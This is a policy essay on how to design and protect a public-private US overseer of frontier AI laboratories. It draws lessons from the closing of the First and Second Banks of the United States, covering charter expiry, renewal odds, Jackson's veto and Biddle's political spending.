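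Populists on the left and right share the same suspicion for other reasons. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) presents the midterms as a fight against "tech oligarchs". On the right, Gage identifies a group of Trump supporters who share the left's dislike of Big Tech and its data centers. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, gave the *Newsweek* panel his version of what AI executives tell Washington: "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really." That may be unfair to some executives, but people would find it easy to believe if the overseer couldn't impose penalties.

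The opposite attack is that an overseer would be a cartel. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing and government power over risky training, David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). People who make this charge generally mean that large companies ask for rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Leading the Future's backers also hold that regulation entrenches incumbents, although part of their money comes from an incumbent's president.

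The charge has some merit. A team of auditors costs about as much at a new laboratory as at Google, so it takes a far larger share of the new laboratory's budget. A company trying to catch up would also face the full requirements just as it became a serious competitor. But Amodei's waiting period would delay Anthropic as well as its competitors, and the plan is aimed at frontier laboratories, so it would have little effect on a small firm building an ordinary product. The charge is stronger against the Standards Authority, where three incumbents would write standards for a market that others want to enter.

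These critics want opposite things, but both sides could be right about the same body. An overseer might go easy on its founders and be slow and expensive for everyone else. Its designers will find it hard to satisfy both sides, because tougher tests raise costs for newcomers and lighter ones look like favors to the industry. But if the overseer published how long each company waited for a decision, how much it paid and what the tests found, outsiders could check whether Google got easier treatment than a start-up.

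According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, though Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections. A populist can already describe the gift as a lab buying its own regulator, and someone who agrees with Sacks can describe it as a lab buying rules to hold back its rivals.

### Could the same anger create an overseer?

Populist anger need not threaten a body that oversees AI, because most Americans in 2026 want more control of AI than they have. The Second Bank was threatened when Andrew Jackson took his case against it to the voters, but its enemies wanted less of it. A candidate who ran against AI regulation now would be running against a majority of both parties. Hashim (2026) was optimistic in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, which the AI policy publication *Transformer* ran the morning after the election. Hashim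 expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. Democrats looked likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would still need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Hashim also thinks lawmakers now have less reason to fear the industry's money.

This is plausible, and the trend in opinion helps. In December 2025, only 7% of Americans placed AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, according to Navigator Research. By October 2026, 21% did. But a bill still needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump has been one of the few national politicians to speak up for data centers.

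The other reason for doubt is that broad support can be shallow. AI came last of 13 issues in the poll for Bores's group, and the share choosing it in Navigator's polling had tripled to 21% but was still far behind the 61% who chose inflation and the cost of living. Members of Congress usually risk little by disappointing people on an issue that those people rank so low. The companies, by contrast, will care about every clause of the bill and will keep paying attention after the subject has left the news. The public's anger might therefore be enough to pass a law but too diffuse to keep the companies from weakening it, unless organized groups defend the overseer.

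Low trust is a particular problem for a public-private body because most people in the USC survey distrusted both of the partners it would bring together. They might still accept it, since people may prefer a regulator they don't much like to none at all, but it would start with little goodwill to draw on after its first mistake. If a model it had approved caused a serious accident, voters who had demanded more control could partly blame the overseer, and opponents who never wanted it would readily agree.

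Navigator's result suggests that the body could build some goodwill early by giving independent experts a majority of the board's votes, and by choosing people who have not worked for the laboratories and don't expect to. Finding enough of them may be difficult, since many of the engineers who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

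## A charter that expires: the First Bank of the United States

An overseer needs goodwill most when its charter is about to expire and Congress must vote to extend it. The First Bank of the United States reached that point in 1811 with a good record and the Treasury secretary's support. It still closed, because the charter would lapse without a new law and opponents only had to block the renewal bill.

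### What the charter contained

President George Washington signed the charter on February 25, 1791. Much of the text, which Mount Vernon reproduces in full as *Act to incorporate the subscribers to the Bank of the United States*, looks like an attempt to answer critics in advance.

The Bank could raise $10 million by selling 25,000 shares at $400 each. Private buyers paid a quarter of the price in gold or silver and the rest in federal bonds, which created demand for the new government's debt. The president could buy up to $2 million of the shares for the public, a one-fifth stake, with money lent by the Bank. The stake brought dividends but no right to appoint any of the 25 directors. The Treasury had sold its last shares by 1802, so the government had no dividends to lose when Congress fought over renewing the charter.

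Shareholders elected the directors every year, under a voting scale that favored small investors. Someone with two shares had one vote and someone with 100 shares had 20. The maximum was 30 votes, for 200 or more shares. *Federal and State Commercial Banking Policy in the Federalist Era and Beyond* (Bodenhorn 2010) traces this concern about large shareholders' power to a fight in Pennsylvania in the 1780s over an earlier bank, the Bank of North America, which gave one vote for every share. William Findlay, a state legislator, warned that such charters created "little aristocracies".

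Foreigners could own shares, but every director had to be an American citizen. Only shareholders living in the United States could vote by proxy, so an investor in London would have had to cross the Atlantic to vote.

The Treasury secretary could demand figures as often as once a week on the Bank's capital, debts, deposits, notes and cash, and could inspect the general accounts behind them, but not customers' private accounts. These powers did not cover what critics most wanted to know, which was who owned and ran the Bank. In January 1811, after almost twenty years of supervision, the House asked Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin who the directors and shareholders were. He replied, in the Treasury Department's *Bank of the United States*, that with very few exceptions he did not know their names. An AI overseer could easily avoid this embarrassment by publishing from the start who funds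 it and who sits on its committees.

The charter ran until March 4, 1811, and Congress promised not to create a competing bank before then. Hill recounts that James Madison, then a member of the House, thought the twenty-year term was too long for an untried institution. Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury secretary who designed the Bank, had reason to think any end date was dangerous. Bodenhorn points out that Hamilton had ruled out the Bank of North America as a national bank because its charter would expire after fourteen years.

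### An argument about one word

The Constitution lists the powers of Congress, and creating a bank is not among them. It also lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for using those powers. Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, urged Washington to veto the bank bill. In his *Opinion on the Constitutionality of the Bill for Establishing a National Bank*, Jefferson argued that a means is necessary only if a listed power would be useless without it. He considered the bank merely convenient, because the government could collect taxes and pay its debts without one.

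Hamilton answered eight days later in his *Opinion on the Constitutionality of an Act to Establish a Bank*. He wrote that "necessary" often means no more than useful, and that a corporation is only a tool, which Congress could use wherever the corporation had a natural relation to one of the government's lawful ends. In his example, Congress could not create a company to police Philadelphia, but it could create one to help collect federal taxes.

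Washington sided with Hamilton. Congress had already passed the bill, by 39 to 20 in the House and without a recorded count in the Senate, according to Econlib's *Bank Controversies*. But the Supreme Court did not rule on whether Congress could charter a bank until 1819, in a case about the Second Bank. The question was therefore still open when the charter expired in 1811, and the expiry guaranteed opponents a chance to repeat the argument they had lost in 1791.

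### The vote of 1811

The Bank's shareholders asked for renewal in 1808, three years before the charter expired. Gallatin supported them but held back his reply until March 2, 1809, two days before Madison succeeded Jefferson. He recommended renewal and proposed tripling the Bank's capital to $30 million. Congress did not begin serious debate until January 1811, when the charter had about two months left.

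Virginia's legislature instructed its senators to oppose renewal. The House killed its renewal bill by 65 votes to 64. A Senate committee then asked Gallatin for his opinion. He replied that the Bank had handled the Treasury's business with "perfect security" and that Congress could meet the objections to the charter by amending it. His reply is in FRASER, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's archive of historical documents.

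On February 20 the Senate split 17 to 17 on a motion to kill its own version of the bill. Vice President George Clinton broke the tie in favor of the motion. In a short speech, he said that government "is not to be strengthened by an assumption of doubtful powers" (Hatfield, 1997, *George Clinton*). The vote is famous, but Clinton could not have saved the Bank alone because the House bill was already dead.

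The Bank then asked for a short extension so that it could collect its debts and close in an orderly way. Committees in both chambers refused (their reports are also in FRASER). The House committee accepted that an extension would make closing easier, but believed Congress could not extend a charter it had never had the power to grant. The Senate committee, led by Henry Clay, also worried that the Bank would use the extra time to win a longer renewal. The Bank closed on March 3.

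### Why it lost

Opponents mostly gave constitutional reasons. Bodenhorn counts 39 recorded speeches on renewal in Congress, 35 of which returned to the constitutional question. The historian Bray Hammond doubted the speakers' sincerity, since Madison had dropped his own constitutional objections by then. The refusal of a short extension suggests that some were sincere, because the House committee admitted that the practical arguments favored granting one. Still, people find a principle more persuasive when it suits their interests, and many opponents had other reasons to want the Bank gone.

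State banks had the clearest financial motive to oppose renewal. In January 1811 the First Bank held about $1.9 million of the Treasury's $2.8 million in cash and had about $5 million of its own notes in circulation. If it closed, state banks could compete for the deposits and replace its notes with their own. They would also be free of a rival that could restrain their lending. The ABA Banking Journal reports that they lobbied against renewal. But Bodenhorn finds that the Bank's most outspoken supporters included city bankers who used its branches to move money between regions. In AI, the closest equivalent might be private auditing firms that could take over an overseer's work if it closed.

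The complaint about foreign ownership worked better as a slogan than as an argument. Foreigners held nearly three-quarters of the shares, and relations with Britain were bad. A petition with 80 signers called renewal a $60 million gift to the Federalists, the party that had founded the Bank, and to "British influence". But the foreign shareholders had almost no say in running the Bank, though its defenders had to explain proxy voting to show this. Gallatin had also suggested that Congress could replace the foreign shareholders with new investors, whereas closing the Bank meant sending about $7 million back to Europe.

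The Democratic-Republicans controlled the government and fought on both sides, so feuds within the party explain the result better than party loyalty does. Clinton had wanted the presidency that Madison won in 1808, and his supporters had helped keep Gallatin from becoming secretary of state. Defeating the Bank hurt both men. But Clinton's vote also fit his convictions, because he had opposed the Constitution in 1788 out of fear of federal power.

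The evidence favors the view that members of Congress voted on the Bank from a mixture of motives. Jenkins and Weidenmier (1999), in *Ideology, Economic Interests, and Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, examined votes on Bank legislation from 1811 to 1816 and argued that ideology and economic interests together explain the votes better than ideology alone. Because the margin in the House was one vote, any of these motives could have been decisive.

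*Fear and Loathing of Central Banks in America* (Bryan and Champ, 2002) concludes that the Bank closed because people were uneasy about its very existence, although they generally thought it had managed the government's money well. The harm from closing it took time to appear. In March 1811, Clay's committee reported that the distress people had predicted in Philadelphia was far from materializing. During the War of 1812, the government had to borrow from many small state banks, and in some regions their notes lost 20% to 25% of their value against gold and silver. Closing an AI overseer might also look harmless for a year or two, which would make its defenders' warnings seem exaggerated.

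### Who has to win the vote

The First Bank's opponents could block its renewal by voting no, even if they disagreed about what was wrong with it or what should replace it. An AI overseer facing renewal could lose in the same way if senators who thought it too strict voted with senators who thought it a front for the industry.

An expiry date makes a public body easier to end, because its supporters must win over the House, the Senate and the president to renew it, while opponents of a permanent body must win over all three to abolish it. Suppose each of the three supports the body with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Ignoring veto overrides, the probability of renewal is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, and the probability of abolishing a permanent body is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.

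| How the three decide | Chance that an expiring body wins renewal | Chance that a permanent body survives a repeal attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 34.3% | 97.3% |
| Always together | 70% | 70% |

A body with solid support in all three places would therefore probably fail to win renewal. For even odds, it would need about a 79% chance of support in each.

Even if opponents tried to repeal a permanent body once in every two-year Congress for twenty years, with independent odds each time, it would have a probability of about 0.76 of surviving all ten attempts. That is more than double the expiring body's chance of surviving a single renewal, and the expiring body could also face repeal attempts before then.

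A more serious objection is that the House, the Senate and the president may not decide independently. If they always agree, they are in effect making one decision, and a permanent charter gives no extra protection. Pennsylvania came close to this in 1785, when it had a single legislative chamber and no governor's veto. That year it repealed the Bank of North America's supposedly perpetual charter. When one party controls Congress and the presidency, the three are more likely to agree. Divided government, which begins again in January 2027, makes any law harder to pass, which makes a permanent body harder to abolish and an expiring one harder to renew.

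The First Bank would probably have survived the 1811 votes that closed it if its charter had been permanent. If the same members had voted to repeal a permanent charter, the bill would have passed both chambers by a single vote and gone to President Madison. He might well have vetoed it, since he had come to accept the Bank and his own Treasury secretary was its leading defender. An override would have taken 86 of the 129 House members who voted, and the Bank's opponents had 65.

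A charter can also lapse because a renewal bill never gets a vote. In the summer of 2015 the charter of the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps finance American exports, lapsed even though most members of Congress supported the bank. The chairman of the House committee responsible for it opposed renewal and would not advance a bill. Members eventually used a petition to force a vote, and the House passed renewal by 313 to 118. By the time the renewal became law in December, the bank had been unable to make new loans for five months.

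### How the Federal Reserve lost its end date

The regional Reserve Banks' original twenty-year charters would have run out in 1934. The McFadden Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed in February 1927, removed the end date and let the banks continue until Congress dissolved them or they forfeited their charters by breaking the law.

Most of the argument over the McFadden Act was about whether national banks could open more branches. The Reserve Banks thus gained permanent charters as part of a larger bargain, in prosperous times and seven years before their original charters were due to expire. By 1933 Representative Louis McFadden, for whom the act was named, was trying to impeach members of the Federal Reserve Board. Under the original term, he and his allies could have tried to block renewal the following year, but with the charters permanent, they would have needed to pass a law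 to end them.

Congress continued to change the Federal Reserve's design after making its charter permanent in 1927. It reorganized the governing board in 1935 and has amended the Fed's powers many times since. The permanent charter let Congress debate these changes without also deciding each time whether the institution should exist.

### Should an AI law expire?

The case for an end date is stronger in AI than it was in banking, because the rules will become outdated quickly. A threshold based on training computation could cover too many models within a few years, or miss the dangerous ones. Congress may also find that it required testing at the wrong stage or chose the wrong agency as supervisor. An end date would force Congress to review these choices, and would let voters reconsider a body that an earlier Congress had created.

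Jefferson made the general argument for laws that expire. In Bodenhorn's summary, he believed that each generation should be free to make its own choices, and that even bad laws acquire supporters who make them hard to repeal. He also thought good laws would be easier to renew, but the First Bank is evidence against that. A captured AI overseer might even find renewal easier than an honest one would, because its industry would lobby for it.

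An end date can also discipline a body while its charter is still in force. Gallatin saw the First Bank's dependence on the government for a charter as a source of public control. But legislators can use the same dependence to extract favors. Bodenhorn reports that in 1830 Pennsylvania required a bank to lend the state $4 million at below-market rates. An AI overseer would have little money to offer, but it could offer leniency. In its last years it would need support in Congress, and the large laboratories could help it win that support in return for less demanding tests.

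Some senators who would reject a permanent body will still accept a temporary one, and a ten-year overseer is better than none. If the body is temporary, the statute should require a renewal vote at least three years before the end date, so that supporters have time to try again after a defeat. The First Bank's shareholders applied for renewal three years before their charter expired, but nothing required Congress to vote on their request.

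A better compromise is regular review that does not put the body's existence at risk. The European Union's AI Act has no end date, but it requires the European Commission to evaluate the law every four years and propose changes where needed. Legislators can ignore a review, but Congress could make that less likely by promising a prompt yes-or-no vote on the reviewers' proposals, as it has done for trade agreements. If the proposals failed, the body would continue under its existing rules.

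Congress could also require the supervising agency to update technical rules by set deadlines, such as revising the training threshold every two years. The old threshold should stay in force until the new one is ready. If it lapsed automatically, a hostile administration could end oversight just by missing the deadline.

If Congress does choose an end date for the whole body, it should decide in advance what happens the next day. The First Bank's charter left this unclear. Less than six weeks before the charter expired, Gallatin warned the House that people might no longer be able to pay their taxes with the Bank's notes. An AI overseer would hold confidential test results and reports of unfixed security flaws, and Congress should name in the statute who takes charge of them.

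## A president against the Second Bank of the United States

Congress chartered the Second Bank in April 1816, five years after it let the First Bank close, because the government had struggled to finance the War of 1812 without a national bank. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank's constitutionality in 1819, and both chambers of Congress voted to renew its charter in 1832. President Andrew Jackson still destroyed it with his veto and his control of the Treasury. Nicholas Biddle, the Bank's president, defended it in ways that made Jackson's accusations easier to believe.

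### What Congress created in 1816

The Bank had $35 million in capital, divided into 350,000 shares of $100 each. The government took 70,000 of the shares. According to Stephen Campbell's *Bankrolling the Republic*, the entire federal budget for 1832 was about the same size as the Bank's capital.

Under the terms in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Charter der Second Bank of the United States, 1816*, the U.S. president appointed five of the Bank's 25 directors with the Senate's consent, and private shareholders elected the other 20. The Bank paid the government $1.5 million and moved public money around the country without charge. In return, it held the government's deposits, the government accepted its notes as payment, and Congress promised not to create a competing national bank for 20 years.

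On paper, outsiders could check the Bank closely. The Treasury could demand figures every week, as it could from the First Bank, and a committee of either chamber of Congress could inspect the books. If the president believed the Bank had broken its charter, he could order a lawsuit to revoke it. A jury would decide the disputed facts, and the Supreme Court could hear an appeal. The Bank had no such protections against losing public deposits. The Treasury secretary could order public money placed elsewhere at any time, and only had to give Congress the reasons afterward.

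Biddle had few rivals inside the Bank after he became its president in 1823. Campbell finds that he sat on all but one of its committees, personally chose who sat on the committee that judged loan applications, and controlled more than 30% of the shareholders' votes for directors. The five public directors were meant to protect the public's interest, but private directors, who tended to work closely with Biddle, outnumbered them four to one. Directors could serve only three years in any four, but the charter exempted the president, so Biddle stayed while anyone who might have learned enough to challenge him had to leave. A few public directors on an AI body's board would be just as weak if one long-serving executive chose the committees that judged the models.

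### A victory in court

The Bank began badly under its first president, William Jones, who lent too much and then cut back too fast. His successor, Langdon Cheves, halved the number of Bank notes in circulation, foreclosed on mortgages and demanded gold and silver from state banks, many of which went bankrupt. Hill notes that the slump was worldwide but finds that the Bank made it worse in the United States. People who lost farms and jobs in the panic of 1819 had little reason to separate the Bank's share of the damage from the effects of the worldwide slump.

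In March 1819, the Supreme Court decided *McCulloch v. Maryland*. Maryland had taxed the Bank's Baltimore branch, and the branch's cashier, James McCulloch, had refused to pay. The justices ruled unanimously that Congress could create a bank as a useful means of carrying out its listed powers, which was essentially Hamilton's argument of 1791. They also ruled that a state could not tax the Bank.

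Although the ruling was a complete victory for the Bank, Ohio officials entered its Chillicothe branch six months later and took more than $100,000 to collect a state tax. The Bank had to return to the Supreme Court to defeat them. Campbell adds that several of the Court's decisions in these years hurt the Bank's reputation because they seemed to favor the wealthy over ordinary Americans. State banks still had to pay the taxes from which the Bank was now exempt, which became one of Jackson's complaints.

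The justices had decided that Congress could have a national bank, but their ruling did not require Congress to keep one or a president to sign its renewal. An AI overseer that survives a constitutional challenge will likewise exist only as long as elected officials want it to.

Biddle repaired much of the damage in the 1820s. The Bank's notes circulated at face value across the country, and the Bank was barely an issue when Jackson won the presidency in 1828.

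### The bid for an early renewal

The conflict began soon after Jackson took office, when members of his administration accused the Bank's branches in Louisville, New Orleans and Portsmouth, New Hampshire, of working against his supporters in elections. Economic Historian's *The Bank War* describes Biddle's inquiries into the charges as shams meant to placate the administration. American Heritage's *Old Hickory vs Nicholas Biddle and Second Bank* reports that Biddle also told the Treasury that he and his directors acknowledged "not the slightest responsibility" to it for their officers' political conduct. He may have meant to defend the Bank's independence, but to a president who already suspected the Bank, he seemed to be admitting that nobody could control it.

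In November 1829 Biddle tried to make peace. He offered to have the Bank take over the remaining national debt, so that Jackson could pay it off while in office. In exchange he asked for an early renewal of the charter, which would have sharply raised the Bank's share price. Humanities' *King Andrew and the Bank* (2008) reports that Jackson considered the offer close to a bribe. A few weeks later Jackson questioned the Bank's future in his first annual message to Congress. In 1830 and 1831 he suggested replacing it with a branch of the Treasury that could not make loans or issue notes.

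A compromise was still possible. *This Means (Bank) War!* (Morrison 2015) argues that Jackson and Biddle had agreed on a set of reforms that both preferred to a fight, but that Jackson then came to believe no reform could curb the Bank's growing power. Edwin Perkins (1987) concluded that Congress could have met most of the objections in the veto message without seriously weakening the Bank. If Morrison is right about Jackson's fears, a reformed charter might not have satisfied Jackson, but it would have been harder to veto and might have won over some members of Congress who voted no.

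Biddle instead applied for renewal in January 1832, with four years left on the charter, at the urging of Senator Henry Clay, who was running against Jackson for president that year. They were betting that Jackson would not dare to veto the renewal before the November election, or would lose votes if he did. Applying early was sensible in itself, because the First Bank's supporters had failed after Congress left the question until the last two months. But applying in an election year at Clay's request made the Bank part of his campaign.

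The bill extended the charter by fifteen years with only slight changes. It passed the Senate by 28 to 20 and the House by 107 to 85. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so the bill was 4 votes short of a veto-proof majority in the Senate and 21 short in the House. Jackson vetoed it on July 10, almost four months before the election. Three days later the Senate voted 22 to 19 to override, well below two-thirds.

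### What the veto message argued

Jackson began his *Veto Message Regarding the Bank of the United States* by conceding that a national bank was convenient for the government and useful to the people. He objected to this particular bank and its owners, and said he would gladly have designed an acceptable one if Congress had asked him.

Jackson called the Bank a monopoly because only its shareholders enjoyed federal banking privileges. Those privileges had pushed its stock far above face value, which he described as a gift of many millions of dollars to the shareholders. He also objected to the promise not to charter a competitor, because it gave away a power that belonged to later Congresses. The Bank's defenders could answer that it had paid for its privileges in cash and free services, but the bill would have renewed them for the same owners without competing bids.

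Jackson objected to the Bank's foreign owners, although they typically held around 20% of the shares and could neither vote for directors nor serve as directors. *Humanities* calls this restriction an almost ideal way to bring foreign capital into a developing economy. But Jackson argued that if foreigners bought more shares and could not vote them, control would pass to a smaller and smaller group of Americans.

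The arithmetic partly supports Jackson. The government and foreigners each held 20% of the shares, and neither could vote for the twenty private directors. Americans held the other 60%, so a majority of the votes required just over 30% of the Bank's shares. If foreign ownership had doubled, just over 20% would have been enough. The charter made control harder by limiting each shareholder to 30 votes, but Biddle's control of the shareholders' votes suggests that Jackson was right to worry about concentration. Jackson had a much weaker case for warning that the remaining shareholders would become servants of foreign powers.

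In the best-known passage, Jackson accepted that talent, hard work and thrift would always make some people richer than others. He objected when the law added privileges "to make the rich richer and the potent more powerful", while farmers, mechanics and laborers had neither the time nor the means to get similar favors. This argument about access to government applies easily to an AI body. A laboratory that helps write the tests has a favor that a small company, or a bookkeeper worried about losing a job, can't get.

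Jackson made two arguments in answer to *McCulloch*. The first was that each officer who swears to support the Constitution must support it "as he understands it", so the Supreme Court's opinion could influence a president only by the force of its reasoning. The second did not depend on the first. When the Court upheld the Bank in 1819, it left lawmakers to decide how necessary any particular feature of the Bank was. Jackson used that deference against the Bank in 1832, arguing that because a president takes part in making laws, he was entitled to examine the features one by one and find them unnecessary.

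Jackson also told Congress in the message that the coming election would deliver "the verdict of public opinion." Both campaigns then distributed the message. Hammond (1956) recounts that Biddle circulated copies, expecting readers to agree that it was hollow demagoguery. Jackson beat Clay by 219 electoral votes to 49.

### Removing the deposits

Jackson took his re-election as permission to destroy the Bank before its charter expired. Clay disagreed, and told the Senate that re-election no more proved public support for all of a president's opinions than for his illnesses. The House was not persuaded either, and voted 109 to 46 in March 1833 that the government's deposits were safe in the Bank.

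The charter gave the Treasury secretary the power to move the government's deposits. In 1833 Jackson appointed William Duane, a known critic of the Bank, as secretary and told him to move them. Duane refused, partly because Congress had assigned the decision to the secretary and not to the president. Jackson dismissed him in September and replaced him with Roger Taney, who began putting public money in state banks. One of the first was a Baltimore bank in which Taney had an interest.

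The clause gave the decision to the secretary rather than the president, but Jackson could replace secretaries until he found one who agreed with him. Congress was out of session until December, so the transfers were well under way before Taney had to explain them. By the time the Senate refused to confirm him the following June, the Bank had lost most of the federal deposits.

The Bank stood to lose about $10 million, so Biddle raised interest rates, limited credit and called in loans. Merchants and state banks that depended on the Bank had to press their own borrowers, and the economy slumped from the fall of 1833 to the summer of 1834.

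Some of the Bank's reduction in lending was prudent, because a bank that loses a large depositor needs to build up its reserves. But Campbell, in *Nicholas Biddle and the Bank War*, also finds evidence that Biddle wanted to hurt the public enough to convince it that a national bank was indispensable. Hill likewise reports that Biddle hoped to turn people against Jackson and force the return of the deposits. The timing fits that explanation, since the Bank moved to resume normal lending after Congress went home in the summer of 1834 without renewing the charter.

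The squeeze badly damaged the Bank's reputation. When a delegation asked Jackson for relief, he told its members to "Go to the monster", meaning the Bank. Biddle lost support among merchants, farmers, friendly governors and even members of his own board. Jackson had warned for years that a private bank should not have the power to damage the whole economy, and Biddle had now shown that the Bank had that power.

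| Date | Question | For the Bank | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1832 | Senate: renew the charter | 28 | 20 |
| July 1832 | House: renew the charter | 107 | 85 |
| July 1832 | Senate: override the veto | 22 | 19 |
| March 1833 | House: the deposits are safe in the Bank | 109 | 46 |
| March 1834 | Senate: censure Jackson | 26 | 20 |
| April 1834 | House: the Bank should not get a new charter | 82 | 134 |
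| April 1834 | House: the deposits should stay out of the Bank | 103 | 118 |

The Bank's side had more votes on every one of these questions until April 1834, after the veto, the removal of the federal deposits and the squeeze on credit. The Senate censured Jackson, the only time it has censured a president, but the censure did not restore the deposits, and Jackson's party erased it from the record in 1837. Voters defeated many of the Bank's allies in the congressional elections of 1834, and the federal charter expired in March 1836. The Bank continued under a Pennsylvania charter, took more risks and closed for good in 1841. We can learn little from that failure about how the Bank would have behaved if it had kept its federal duties and deposits.

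### Money for politicians and editors

Jackson's supporters also accused the Bank of buying newspapers and members of Congress. Campbell estimates from the surviving accounts that the Bank spent between $50,000 and $100,000 defending itself before the veto, mostly on printing and distributing reports, speeches and articles. Campbell also estimates that, over the same period, editors borrowed perhaps $100,000 from the Bank and members of Congress between $150,000 and $200,000. The biographer Robert Remini thought the Bank spent around $100,000 to defeat Jackson, while the historian Thomas Govan, who strongly favored Biddle, put its spending on documents in 1831 and 1832 at $80,000.

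The Bank's loans to members of Congress look worse than they were. A Senate report listed $237,436 in such loans for 1826, before the conflict began, and $238,586 for 1834. The 1832 figure was twice as high, but the report explained the temporary increase. Campbell argues that Morrison took one list of payments to members as evidence of bribery when they were probably salaries, which the Bank paid on the Treasury's behalf. Still, the Bank was lending to people who would vote on its future. Senator Daniel Webster, one of its leading defenders, was also its paid lawyer, and in December 1833 he wrote to remind Biddle that his retainer needed renewing.

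Some of the other dealings were plainly corrupt. Biddle lent $15,000 to James Watson Webb, a New York editor, without taking the application to the board or recording the payment in the Bank's books. In 1831 he sent agents to lobby state legislators in Pennsylvania and New York. One of them, John Norvell, wrote to Biddle that he had lent small sums to legislators in Harrisburg and never expected to get them back, and begged him to burn the letter. Thomas Cadwalader, a director and close ally, considered resigning over secret loans to editors.

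Biddle had a business reason to answer the attacks, because enough hostile articles could have started a run on the Bank. Some of the spending was also done openly, as when the board voted to pay for reprinting favorable congressional reports. But critics accused the Bank of using its money to influence politics, and each reprinted report gave them a little more evidence, even when the report was accurate. An officer at the Richmond branch had warned in 1831 that sending favorable material there would only give local politicians an excuse to attack the Bank.

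A House committee under Augustin Clayton, a Georgia opponent of the Bank, made the Webb loan public in April 1832, while Congress was considering whether to renew the Bank's charter. Two years later, even the Bank's allies in the Senate criticized its spending.

Jackson's side used public resources too. We're History's *A Vast Political Corporation*, which also draws on Campbell's research, describes how the Jacksonians spread campaign material through the Post Office's network of political appointees, much as the Bank used its branches. This was arguably a worse abuse, because taxpayers had no choice about funding it. But it did not hurt Jackson in the same way, because voters could remove a president who misused the Post Office but had no vote on Biddle.

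### Why historians disagree

Arthur Schlesinger Jr. gave the Bank War its most popular interpretation in *The Age of Jackson* (1945). Financial History (2016) quotes his description of it as a battle over whether "property should control the state". He later admitted in The New York Review of Books that growing up during Franklin Roosevelt's fights with big business had shaped his view of Jackson. There is still evidence for his interpretation, since Jackson's veto message set ordinary working people against the privileged, and Jackson then won a large majority of the electoral college.

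Hammond, who had worked at the Federal Reserve Board, thought that ambitious businessmen were using the language of democracy to get rid of a competitor and a restraint on credit. Many of Jackson's advisers were bankers, merchants or manufacturers. In New York, importers paid customs duties with checks on local banks. The Bank then collected the money from those banks, which left them less to lend. Its headquarters and most of its directors were in rival Philadelphia. Hammond conceded that the New Yorkers' grievance "amounted to less than they made out", since trade brought more money into the city than the duties took away. His account explains why some wealthy people wanted the Bank gone better than it explains why so many farmers voted with them.

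Remini's 1967 book on the Bank War is subtitled *A Study in the Growth of Presidential Power*, and the sequence of votes in Congress fits that interpretation well. Congress was ready to renew the Bank's charter in 1832 and to leave the government's deposits there in March 1833, so the Bank would almost certainly have survived without a hostile president. Earlier presidents had generally vetoed only bills they thought unconstitutional, but Jackson also used the veto against a policy he disliked. Rival bankers and resentful farmers supported him, but only he had the power to dismiss Duane, the Treasury secretary who refused to remove the deposits.

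Later historians have paid more attention to the Bank's daily operations. Jane Knodell, in her 2016 book on the Bank, relied on Biddle's letters to his branch managers because his public statements were part of a campaign. She found that the Bank sought a competitive profit while meeting its duties to the Treasury, and concluded that the monetary stability for which Hammond had praised it was a by-product. Matthew Jaremski, reviewing the book, pointed out that even Europe's leading central banks did not yet consistently rescue other banks in a crisis, so her modern standard may be too strict. He also noted that she stayed out of the quarrel between Jackson and Biddle, but her findings still bear on it because they show that a bank can serve the public well while putting its own profits first. Jackson's critics tend to mention only the public service, and his defenders only the pursuit of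 profit.

Campbell (2019), in *What's New in My Book?*, shifts attention to the editors, financiers and postal workers who made careers out of the conflict. His research makes both sides look less principled and suggests that the Bank's money bought surprisingly little, partly because its favorite editors were poor businessmen and less energetic than their opponents.

### Was Jackson's attack democratic?

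This argument returned in August 2025, when President Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. In UnHerd, Sohrab Ahmari compared Trump to Jackson and asked why officials who use the government's authority should be beyond the reach of an elected president. Ahmari argued that the Second Bank had been partly public but largely resisted political control, and had used its resources to influence elections in favor of the wealthy. He granted that the immediate results of destroying it were bad, as state banks lent recklessly and a depression followed.

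Liberal Currents' *Trump Must Lose the Second Bank War* accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. Congress was elected too, and it had chosen to create the Bank and give the Treasury secretary control of the deposits. By dismissing Duane, Jackson took a power that Congress had denied him. The article also cites the historian Daniel Walker Howe, who found that Jackson's victory did nothing to reform the abuses that ordinary people suffered.

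Ahmari has the better case on the veto. The Constitution gives presidents that power, and Jackson used it openly, explained his reasons at length and then faced the voters. The electorate of 1832 was almost entirely white and male, but so was the electorate that chose Congress. Liberal Currents has the better case on the deposits, because Jackson moved them while Congress was away and contrary to a recent House vote.

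The House's votes in April 1834 complicate the second judgment. The newly elected chamber endorsed Jackson's removal of the deposits, which gave it some democratic support, but only after the fact. Representatives who might have preferred to leave the deposits in place in 1833 had to decide in 1834 whether to return them to a bank that was hurting their constituents by restricting credit.

### How an AI overseer should defend itself

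Better conduct might not have saved the Bank, because Jackson distrusted it before Biddle spent anything on the campaign. But the Bank was only four votes short of a veto-proof majority in the Senate, and Biddle gave wavering members several good reasons to vote no. An AI overseer can avoid most of his mistakes if its charter prohibits them before a backlash begins.

The statute should forbid the overseer to donate to campaigns, pay for advertisements or favorable articles, or give paid work to legislators and journalists. It should still be able to publish its findings and answer questions from Congress. These limits would put it at a real disadvantage, because its enemies would be free to campaign against it, but people outside the body can speak for it. Many of the Second Bank's loudest defenders owed the bank money, and the overseer's defenders will be more convincing if it doesn't pay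 them.

The overseer's member companies are a harder problem, since they already spend heavily on elections. If a laboratory that pays fees to the overseer also funds a candidate who supports the overseer, opponents will describe the donation as the overseer's own. Congress probably couldn't ban such spending, because the Supreme Court treats it as protected speech. But Congress could require members to disclose all their political spending on AI, including gifts through nonprofits, and bar their executives from the overseer's board.

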